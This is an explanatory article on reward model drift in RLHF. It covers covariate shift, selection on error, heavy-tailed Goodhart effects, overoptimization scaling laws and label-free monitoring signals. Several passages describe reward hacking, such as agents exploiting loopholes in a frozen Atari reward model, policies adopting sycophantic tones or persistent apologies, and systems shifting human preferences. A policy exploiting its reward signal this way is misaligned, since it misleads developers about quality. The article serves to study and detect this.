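# Detecting and correcting reward model drift during policy training

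## What a reward model is and what it means for one to drift

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model generates text, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. A training run needs far more scores than people can supply, so the reward model scores responses in their place. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models. The language model being trained is called the policy, the usual term in reinforcement learning for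 a rule that chooses actions, which here are pieces of text.

Developers train the reward model on judgements of text from an early version of the policy. Policy training then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score text that looks less and less like its own training data. Its scores can keep rising while the quality of the text falls. Reward model drift is this loss of accuracy on the policy's current outputs. The name is slightly misleading, because the reward model's parameters usually stay fixed during policy training and only the text it scores changes.

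### The training loop

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, and their procedure is still a good template. They started from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the post's original author, and asked paid labelers to pick the better of two. They published 64,832 of these comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Because people disagree this often, even an excellent reward model will contradict many individual labels.

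The next step is to fit the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues took the fine-tuned language model and added an output layer that produces one number. The labels are choices between two responses, though, so something has to connect scores to choices. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. For a prompt x and responses a and b with scores r(x, a) and r(x, b):

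P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose one summary scores 2.3 and the other 1.3. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose the first summary 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The fitting procedure looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the loss

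L = −E[log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))]

where a is now the response that the labeler preferred and E is the average over the dataset. If the labeler did choose the summary with 2.3, that pair adds 0.31 to the loss before averaging. If the labeler chose the other one, it adds 1.31.

These formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the results, and a raw score has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

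The last step trains the policy on the scores, in their case with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The reward for a response y is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability the current policy assigns to the response, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the fixed starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence between the two models, which measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved. Stiennon and colleagues included the term to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

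The ideal policy for this trade-off is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). This form is known as exponential tilting, and *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) links it to the problem of distribution shift. If two responses are equally likely under π₀ and one scores 0.2 higher, then with β = 0.1 the ideal policy makes that response e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. This happens whether the extra 0.2 reflects real quality or an error in the reward model. A real run only approximates the ideal policy, and how closely depends on the size of the model and the optimization procedure.

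Developers can repeat the whole loop. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labelers and retraining their models on everything collected so far. Casper and colleagues note that with large language models, developers often run the steps one after another. The policy may then train for a long time against a reward model that is no longer being updated.

### Covariate shift and concept change

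Streaming machine learning studies models that make predictions on data arriving over time, and it has established terms for how that data changes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a stream as a sequence of pairs (X, y), an input and its label, drawn at time t from a joint distribution p(X, y). Drift occurs when that distribution differs between two times. Since p(X, y) = p(X) · p(y | X), drift can come from a change in either factor.

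Covariate shift is a change in p(X), the mix of inputs, while p(y | X), the rule that ties labels to inputs, stays the same. The streaming literature often calls it virtual drift. Concept change is a change in p(y | X), which the same literature usually calls real drift. Gama (2013) gives the example of someone who follows an online news stream. The mix of articles stays the same but the reader's interests change, so an article they would have found interesting last year no longer interests them. If the reader's interests had stayed the same and the site had begun to cover a new sport, that would be covariate shift.

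The distinction matters in practice because a change in the inputs (covariate shift) can be detected from the inputs alone, while a change in the labeling rule (concept change) can typically be detected only from labels. In an experiment in *What Changed?* (2026), receiving labels 1,000 or 2,000 samples late delayed the detection of concept change from 1,300 samples to 2,300 or 3,300, but did not delay the detection of covariate shift.

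For a reward model, the input is a prompt with a pair of responses, and the label is the preference between them. As the policy trains, the responses change, but a person shown any given pair would still choose as before. This is covariate shift. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the same parallel and defines the "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the distribution that produced its training comparisons and on the optimized policy's outputs.

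Covariate shift is harmful because real reward models are wrong about some texts, partly for lack of data. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, point out that many different scoring functions fit the same feedback perfectly and disagree elsewhere, and that the feedback covers a minuscule share of possible texts. The Reddit data, for example, has about 65,000 comparisons and limits summaries to 48 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^216 possible texts of that length.

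More comparisons of the starting policy's outputs would not fully solve the problem either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, which is surely realistic. Fitting then finds the parameters that best match human judgement on the starting policy's outputs. A later policy's outputs generally call for different parameters, so the old ones do worse on them than the best available ones would, even if they were fitted to unlimited comparisons from the starting policy. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to a short stretch of a curve, more points from that stretch do not improve the fit further along.

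How much damage drift does depends on where the new inputs lie. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes "expansionary" virtual drift, in which inputs enter a region the earlier data never covered. A policy causes this kind of drift when it starts using a new style or format, and the reward model then has to extrapolate.

Concept change happens when people change how they judge responses. A company may issue new guidelines that tell annotators to mark down flattery, or users may tire of a style they once liked. Stiennon and colleagues revised their data collection procedures while labels were accumulating, and Casper and colleagues list changing preferences among the basic difficulties of reward modeling. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyzes a more awkward case, in which the raters' state shifts systematically while they work. Such a shift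 can pass into the reward model and from there into the policy. When new guidelines make old labels out of date, retraining on new labels is the right response, but it makes matters worse if the raters' state has distorted the new labels.

Both changes can also happen together, as the survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) notes about data streams in general. If a reward model fails on this month's outputs, the cause may be unfamiliar text, new labeling standards, or both. Having annotators rejudge a sample of old pairs would help separate the causes, because the pairs are the same, so any systematic change in the answers must come from the labeling side.

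### How policy training differs from an ordinary stream

Researchers developed streaming methods for data such as sensor readings, transactions and clicks. Policy training differs in three ways: the reward model causes the shift in its own inputs, the shift is toward inputs that the reward model scores wrongly, and labels exist only if someone pays for them.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. They contrast this with a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy winter roads, a change the predictor did not cause. In RLHF, the reward model's scores determine how the policy changes, and the changed policy writes the next texts to be scored. Gathering new feedback during training does not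 remove this loop. Casper and colleagues warn that features with overestimated rewards will gradually become more common in the feedback data while underestimated ones disappear, which leaves little to compare and makes the error hard to correct. The policy might even produce concept change because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, a system trained on human feedback can also improve its results by changing what people prefer.

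The overview *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines concept drift as an unforeseeable change in the process that generates the data. The shift that training causes in a policy's outputs is foreseeable, and developers can measure it directly because they can compute the probability of any response under both the old policy and the new one. But training is meant to change the policy, so an alarm that fires whenever the reward model's inputs change would fire in every successful run. Developers need to check whether the reward model still ranks the new outputs correctly. The shift also tends to build up over many small updates, with no clear before and after. Streaming researchers call this incremental drift, and Cerqueira and colleagues left it out of their benchmark of 14 detection methods, which covers abrupt and gradual transitions between two distinct states.

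The most serious difference is probably the direction of the movement. Policy training makes responses that the reward model scores too highly more likely and responses that it scores too low rarer, whereas winter weather does not single out the roads where a crash predictor performs worst. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to apologize persistently, and training collapsed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an earlier Atari example in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted. Among streaming problems, spam filtering is the closest comparison, since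 spammers also look for whatever gets through.

Labels are also harder to obtain than in many ordinary data streams, where the outcome becomes known after a while, such as whether a customer clicked or a borrower repaid. To find out whether a new response is better than another, a person or some other independent judge has to compare them, which Ackermann and colleagues describe as costly and time-consuming. Held-out comparisons from the original dataset can't replace these new labels. If the reward model and the test pairs are both fixed, its accuracy on them stays the same throughout policy training, however badly it comes to score the policy's outputs.

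### The gold reward model set-up

The cost of labels is also a problem for research, because experimenters want to know the true quality of the outputs at many points in many training runs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and its score is the true reward by definition.

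Gao and colleagues used a policy to generate pairs of responses, which the gold model scored, and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, held out 10% for validation, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. These smaller models, called proxies, play the role of an ordinary reward model. The researchers then optimized a policy against a proxy's score while the gold model scored the same outputs without influencing the optimization. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. Plotting both scores against KL divergence shows where the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall, which is called overoptimization. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the proxies are smaller than the gold model to mimic the real situation, in which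 even a large reward model is a simplified copy of human judgement.

The design is still in use at a larger scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, which makes the simulated judge perfectly consistent. Aouad and colleagues also ran a noisy version, in which they divided the score difference by a noise scale and drew the label at random from the resulting Bradley–Terry probability, so pairs with close scores sometimes get the "wrong" label, as they do with human judges.

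The main limit of the set-up is that the gold model is also a learned scorer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that the results might not carry over to real settings because reward models correlate with one another. If the gold model and the proxy both score a confident tone too highly, both scores rise as the policy grows more confident, and the experiment records an improvement that a careful reader would not see. The gold model presumably also becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the kind of text it was trained on, for the same reasons that the proxy does. Shared errors like these would make drift look milder than it would to human judges. The set-up also cannot show concept change, because a fixed gold model gives a pair of responses the same two scores throughout an experiment.

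## Why a reward model misleads a policy trained against it

Covariate shift and selection on error can each make a policy's score rise faster than its quality. Under covariate shift, the policy moves to outputs for which the reward model's parameters are no longer the best available. Selection on error can occur even among familiar kinds of output, because training favors those that the reward model happens to overrate. The two problems have different remedies. In its simplest form, selection on error slows the growth of true reward but never reverses it, so a fall in quality must have an additional cause.

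### Covariate shift with a misspecified model

A later policy's outputs call for different parameters, as the previous section explained, and Ackermann and colleagues express this as an inequality. Let L(θ; π) be the reward model's average loss on pairs of responses from policy π when its parameters are θ. Developers fit the parameters on pairs from the starting policy π₁. As the number of comparisons grows without limit, the fit approaches θ°, the minimizer of L(θ; π₁). Some updates later the policy is πᵢ, and the best parameters for scoring its outputs are θ*, the minimizer of L(θ; πᵢ). By the definition of a minimum,

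L(θ°; πᵢ) ≥ L(θ*; πᵢ)

The two sides are typically equal only at the first update, while πᵢ is still π₁. After that, the policy updates are wrong too, because they depend on the reward model's parameters. As a result, even unlimited labels and training may not lead to the best policy.

The argument applies only if the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. If one did, it would minimize the loss on every policy's outputs, and θ° and θ* would score responses identically. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so training on unlimited comparisons from π₁ would recover that setting.

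A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the quality of a response depends only on its length x, in hundreds of words, and equals 4x − x². Quality rises up to 200 words and falls after that. Suppose also that the reward model can represent only straight lines, and that the starting policy's responses spread symmetrically around 100 words. The least-squares line through their quality has a slope of 2, no matter how many responses are used to fit it. A policy trained on this line writes longer and longer responses. Their average quality improves until they average 200 words and then declines. If the spread stays the same, average quality at 300 words equals its starting value, while the average score has risen by 4. A line refitted at 300 words would have a slope of −2. The old reward model still scores the longer of any two responses higher, which is the wrong ranking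 when both are over 200 words. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of the same problem, and report that in other experiments their optimized policies produced very long answers where a short one would have been better.

The inequality does not show how large the loss is or whether true reward falls. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate a fall in true reward using a toy task with two-dimensional actions, a true reward with many bumps, and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model was accurate on the first policy's actions, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed, and true reward rose at first and then fell. To correct this, they retrain the reward model with importance weights, aiming for θ* instead of θ°.

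### Selection on error

Now suppose that the reward model is equally reliable on every kind of output, and its errors are pure noise. Across the starting policy's responses to a prompt, let true reward V follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V and normal, with mean 0 and variance s². The expected true reward of a response with score u is then

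E[V | U = u] = u / (1 + s²)

True reward contributes 1 to the variance of the score and error contributes s², and on average true reward makes up the same share, 1/(1 + s²), of any given score. With s = 1, a response that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5. This reward model is still acceptable by ordinary standards, since it ranks 75% of random pairs correctly.

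The simplest way to optimize against a score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With s = 1 and n = 100, the selected response has an average score of 3.5 and an average true reward of 1.8, while selecting by true reward would give an average true reward of 2.5. With n = 10,000, the average score rises to 5.4 and the average true reward to 2.7. The gap between score and true reward widens from 1.8 to 2.7, even though every response came from the starting policy.

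Policy training does much the same thing more gradually. The ideal policy of the previous section weights each response by the exponential of its score. In this normal model, once that policy has moved K nats from the starting policy, its average true reward and average score are

true reward = √(2K / (1 + s²)), score = √(2K · (1 + s²))

At a KL divergence of 8 nats with s = 1, the true reward is 2.8 and the score is 5.7. Both grow with the square root of the KL divergence, and the score is always 1 + s² times the true reward, so the true reward keeps rising as long as the score does. A developer who trusted the score would overestimate the gain but would have no reason to stop training earlier.

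Selection on error can still look like drift. In the example, the correlation between score and true reward is 0.71 across all the starting policy's responses, but only about 0.26 among those scoring more than three standard deviations above average, because the scores there lie close together and differ largely by error. The reward model therefore becomes less accurate on the responses the policy now favors, even though its errors follow the same distribution as before. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that this correlation tends to zero as the score threshold rises, while expected true reward keeps increasing. The paper calls this a benign case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

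The two mechanisms also respond differently to more data from the starting policy. Extra comparisons reduce the part of the error caused by having too few labels, so s² shrinks and selection on error does less damage, but they don't reduce the gap between θ° and θ*.

### What makes true reward fall

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward rises and then falls. They point out that independent normal noise cannot produce this pattern, so either the noise has a different distribution or another factor is involved.

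One possible cause is heavy-tailed error in the reward model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, so extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether too much optimization is useless or harmful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider the case where errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true reward, which has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the required score rises, the average true reward of the responses that reach it eventually returns to what it would be without selection, because nearly all responses with extremely high scores have ordinary true reward and very large errors.

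A KL penalty does not prevent this. Suppose the probability that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. The starting policy produces an error above 10,000 once in a trillion responses. A new policy that produces such errors once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score about 15 points higher. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.02 nats, and its average true reward has hardly changed. With normal errors and s = 1, raising the average score by 15 takes 56 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent, and true reward has no upper bound, true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

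They also checked the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. In the clearest test, Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing useful to a policy. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. This evidence has limits, because Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Still, heavy tails are not the most likely explanation for the falls that researchers have measured in ordinary reward models.

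Error and true reward are more likely to be dependent. If both are normal and their covariance is c, expected true reward is still proportional to the score, with coefficient (1 + c) / (1 + s² + 2c). This coefficient is negative only when c is below −1. Such a reward model would rank even the starting policy's outputs worse than chance, and any validation test would expose it. A fixed linear relationship therefore can't explain a curve that rises and then falls, so the relationship must change along the curve.

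Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an extreme case in which selecting for a high reward model score drives true reward to 0. True reward in their example is never negative and averages 1 before selection, and the reward model's error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where true reward is close to 0. Kwa and colleagues show that an error averaging zero at every level of true reward does not guarantee safety. In their example, large errors occur only among mediocre responses, so the highest scores come almost entirely from those responses, and stronger selection no longer raises true reward without limit.

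| Error in the score | Average true reward as selection gets stronger | Result from |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed, independent of true reward | Rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Normal, correlated with true reward, with the smaller variance | Rises without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of true reward | Returns to its starting level | Kwa and colleagues |
| Heavy-tailed, largest where true reward is low | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

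Covariate shift can make the error depend on the true reward even without heavy tails. In the length example, the error is x² − 2x plus a constant. Past 200 words, it grows as quality declines, so the highest-scoring responses have the largest errors and the lowest quality. Gao and colleagues expect failures outside the training distribution to be the main reason for the fall in their curves. Kwa and colleagues attribute the same fall to dependence between error and true reward. The two explanations are compatible, but neither group tested its own directly.

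### The frozen Atari reward model

The Atari result that Leike and colleagues reproduced comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained game-playing agents together with reward models on nine games. Each reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. Of these, 500 were collected before the main training loop and the rest throughout it. In most experiments, a program with access to the game's real score made the comparisons instead of a human.

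In the test with frozen reward models, a new agent trained for 50 million steps on the reward model from the best run in each game. Although it had a finished reward model from its first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model.

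The frozen model had already trained one successful agent, but its labels covered situations that this agent had met, and the new agent presumably reached others. This fits covariate shift better than selection on error. Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in performance when feedback continued, because annotators could mark down an exploit once it became common. These drops occurred mostly when labels were noisy. The curve for each of the three games comes from a single run, so the curves show that the failure happens but give little evidence of how often.

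### True reward as a function of KL divergence

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall closely enough to fit formulas to it. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. With natural logarithms, gold reward is approximately

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Without its β term, each formula is a straight line in d, which is also what selection on normally distributed errors produces. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the slope of the score and α to selection on noise, and β mostly to failures on unfamiliar outputs.

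For reinforcement learning, the derivative of R is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd

The gain falls to zero when α = β log d, or d = exp(α/β). This is e times the value of d at the peak. Since KL divergence is d², the KL divergence at this point is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Beyond this point, the formula predicts a policy worse than the initial one. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is only 4 times its value at the peak.

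The peak is fairly flat. A reinforcement learning run keeps 95% of the maximum gain if it stops at half the ideal KL divergence, 92% at twice the ideal, and 61% at four times the ideal. The peak's position is harder to predict, because it depends exponentially on α/β. If the true ratio is 3 and an early fit gives 3.3, the predicted KL divergence at the peak is 1.8 times the true value. A developer can therefore miss the peak by some margin and lose little, but would be unwise to rely on the formula alone to find it.

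Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted gold reward up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold at the very start of training. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, gold reward at a given KL divergence did not improve, and the penalty acted much like stopping early. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

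Larger reward models had smaller β coefficients, and α for reinforcement learning barely changed with reward model size. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as much data improved gold reward substantially, but making four passes over the same data did not. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

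Best-of-n sampling never changes the policy, but gold reward falls there too, which makes the two mechanisms harder to separate. The best of 60,000 responses is very rare for the starting policy, and a reward model trained on 90,000 comparisons spread over many prompts has probably seen few like it. Strong selection therefore makes the reward model score unfamiliar kinds of responses, even though the starting policy can produce them.

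The same rise and fall appears in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts. Their win rates against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4, usually rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Policies under weak KL constraints often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The logarithmic formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape, including the factor of 7.4.

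*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a steep fall in policy ratings with a newer kind of reward model, a language model that reads two stories and writes a verdict. The paper uses these judges in online direct preference optimization, in which the current policy writes new pairs of stories, the judge picks a winner and the policy trains on the result. A fixed 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard and rated the policies on an Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings. One 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. Its judge reasoned in writing before each verdict and agreed with the gold judge on 83% of a fixed set of story pairs. The same judge without special training agreed on only 60%, but the policy trained with it was rated 542 at step 460.

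Accuracy on a fixed test set also poorly predicted which judge would train the better policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than answer-only judges, but policies trained against the answer-only judges peaked higher in seven of eight matched settings. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. The ranking also depends on the gold judge, and a limited check with another one was inconclusive.

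### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of all responses suitable as answers. Developers choose M pairs for comparison before they know anything about the rewards or the prompt. A policy that may move at most K nats from the starting policy can then improve average true reward by at most

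σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound has two parts. For the first, a standard inequality between KL divergence and averages limits the gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K), the gain from selection with a perfect score in the normal model above. The second part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Rewards are independent, so the comparisons provide no information about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM candidates, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N) in expectation.

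Extra data raises the bound only slightly, because the number of comparisons, M, enters through a logarithm. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.70 and the bound is 4.17σ, provided that K is at least 8.7 nats. Doubling the comparisons to 600,000 raises the bound by about 4%, to 4.33σ, and ten times the data raises it by 12%. The value of p is a guess, but it has little effect on this result. With p = 0.1, doubling the data raises the bound by 3%.

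The model also suggests that K should grow in step with log(pM), since moving the policy further than the data can support brings no gain. Beyond that point the bound stays flat and doesn't predict a fall. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some datasets and reward models come within a constant factor of the bound, using a construction that compares every pair among √(2M) responses. For very large datasets and KL budgets the factor is √2, but at 300,000 comparisons with p = 0.01 the leading terms of the two bounds are still about 2.0σ and 4.2σ.

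Their experiments support slow growth with M. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and, for each, recorded the highest average gold reward over a range of best-of-n settings on 128 new prompts. For the 0.6-billion-parameter reward models, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. Lines in log M, √M and M explained 99.0%, 80.3% and 57.1%, respectively. The fit was somewhat looser for larger reward models, at 97% for those with 4 billion parameters, and for noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. Only the results for the larger reward models distinguish √log M from log M, and the difference there is small.

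Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy in these experiments. They either picked the best of up to 8,192 responses or reweighted the same responses in proportion to their exponentiated scores. The responses came from the model that had also written the training pairs, so the experiments mainly test selection on error. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can move much further from that model and face more covariate shift. The search also ended at about 8 nats, so the real peak for the largest datasets may lie beyond that point.

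The theory assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison provides no information about similar responses, whereas real reward models generalize from one response to another. It also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores were not exactly normal and had a longer tail on the low side.

The most important restriction for policy training is that both the bound and the experiments assume developers choose all preference pairs before optimization starts. A developer who collects new comparisons on the current policy's outputs can target the responses the policy now favors, and the 4% figure does not apply to those labels. Aouad and colleagues leave this adaptive collection, human preferences, and actual policy training to future work.

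## Warning signs that need no new labels

To check whether the reward model still ranks the policy's outputs correctly, a developer can pay people to compare them. Between these checks, the training run provides other data with little extra effort: the responses, their probabilities under the old and new policies, their scores, and the reward model's internal activations. Statistics of these data can show that the policy or its scores have changed, or that several reward models no longer agree, but not whether the responses have become better or worse. An unusual value is therefore a reason to check quality by other means. The section on drift detectors discusses how large a change should trigger an alarm.

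### KL divergence from the starting policy

A run with a KL penalty already computes the log-probability ratios whose average estimates the KL divergence, so monitoring it takes almost no extra compute. A high value means the policy now writes text that the starting model would rarely have written, so the reward model is more likely to be extrapolating. If the value suddenly grows faster, the policy may have found a new way to raise its score.

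No single KL divergence marks the point where trouble starts, because that point depends on how the responses are scored. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) selected the best of up to 12,500 responses, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to about 8.4 nats. They scored the responses with five reward models trained on data in which 25% of the labels were wrong. Within this range, the gold reward rose and then fell when they averaged the five scores, but it did not fall when they used the lowest of the five.

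KL divergence also measures distance from the starting policy, which may not have produced the reward model's training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a dialogue policy that started from a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The training data consisted of comparisons between responses from a different model, with 52 billion parameters. At the first step of such a run, the KL divergence is zero, but the reward model is already scoring text from a different model than the one that produced its training data.

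The most serious weakness is that some exploits need very little KL divergence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy can cheaply adopt a rare feature that the reward model overvalues, such as a sycophantic tone. If a feature appears in a share q of the starting policy's responses and a share p of the current policy's, the KL divergence must be at least

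p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and it equals this amount if nothing else about the responses changes. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers formatted as lists reached about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. If the starting policy also used lists 8% of the time, the change needed only 0.6 nats. Most of Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs ended somewhere below 150 nats, and a change of 0.6 would be invisible on that scale. Harmless rewording can cost far more. A shift that averages 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token response.

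### The mean and spread of the scores

The average score usually rises during training whether or not quality improves, so a steady rise carries little information. A sudden jump is more informative, as is an average far above any score the reward model gave to the responses it was trained on.

The spread of the scores can reveal an exploit earlier than the average does. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the policy discovers a trick that adds 10 points. When 1% of responses use the trick, the average is up by only 0.1, but the standard deviation has risen to 1.4. When half of them use it, the average is up by 5 and the standard deviation is 5.1. When 99% use it, the standard deviation is back to 1.4. A spread that widens and then narrows therefore suggests that one kind of response has taken over. A spread that only narrows may mean the policy has collapsed onto a few similar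 answers. The same patterns would appear if the policy had discovered a much better way of answering, and you can only tell an exploit from a real improvement by reading the high-scoring responses.

Both statistics also depend on which prompts are in the batch. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so one prompt's scores may be much higher than another's for reasons unrelated to quality. Developers can avoid these false alarms by using the same prompts at every check and computing the spread within each prompt.

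### Confidence and familiarity under shifted inputs

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two responses' scores into a confidence, the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. If confidence fell whenever accuracy did, developers could estimate the reward model's accuracy on new outputs without labels.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used an open OpenAssistant reward model and the summary comparisons published by Stiennon and colleagues, and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. To measure calibration error, they sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The table also shows how well a score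 for detecting unfamiliar inputs picked up each shift, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a shifted example gets a higher value than an unshifted one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% |
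| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% |

Shifted responses harmed the reward model much more than shifted prompts did. This matters for policy training, where the prompts can stay the same while the responses change. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words to vary the size of the shift. Under small shifts in the responses, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, leaving it overconfident. Under very large shifts, confidence dropped too, and calibration became better than on the original data. A policy that changes gradually produces small shifts first, when confidence was least reliable.

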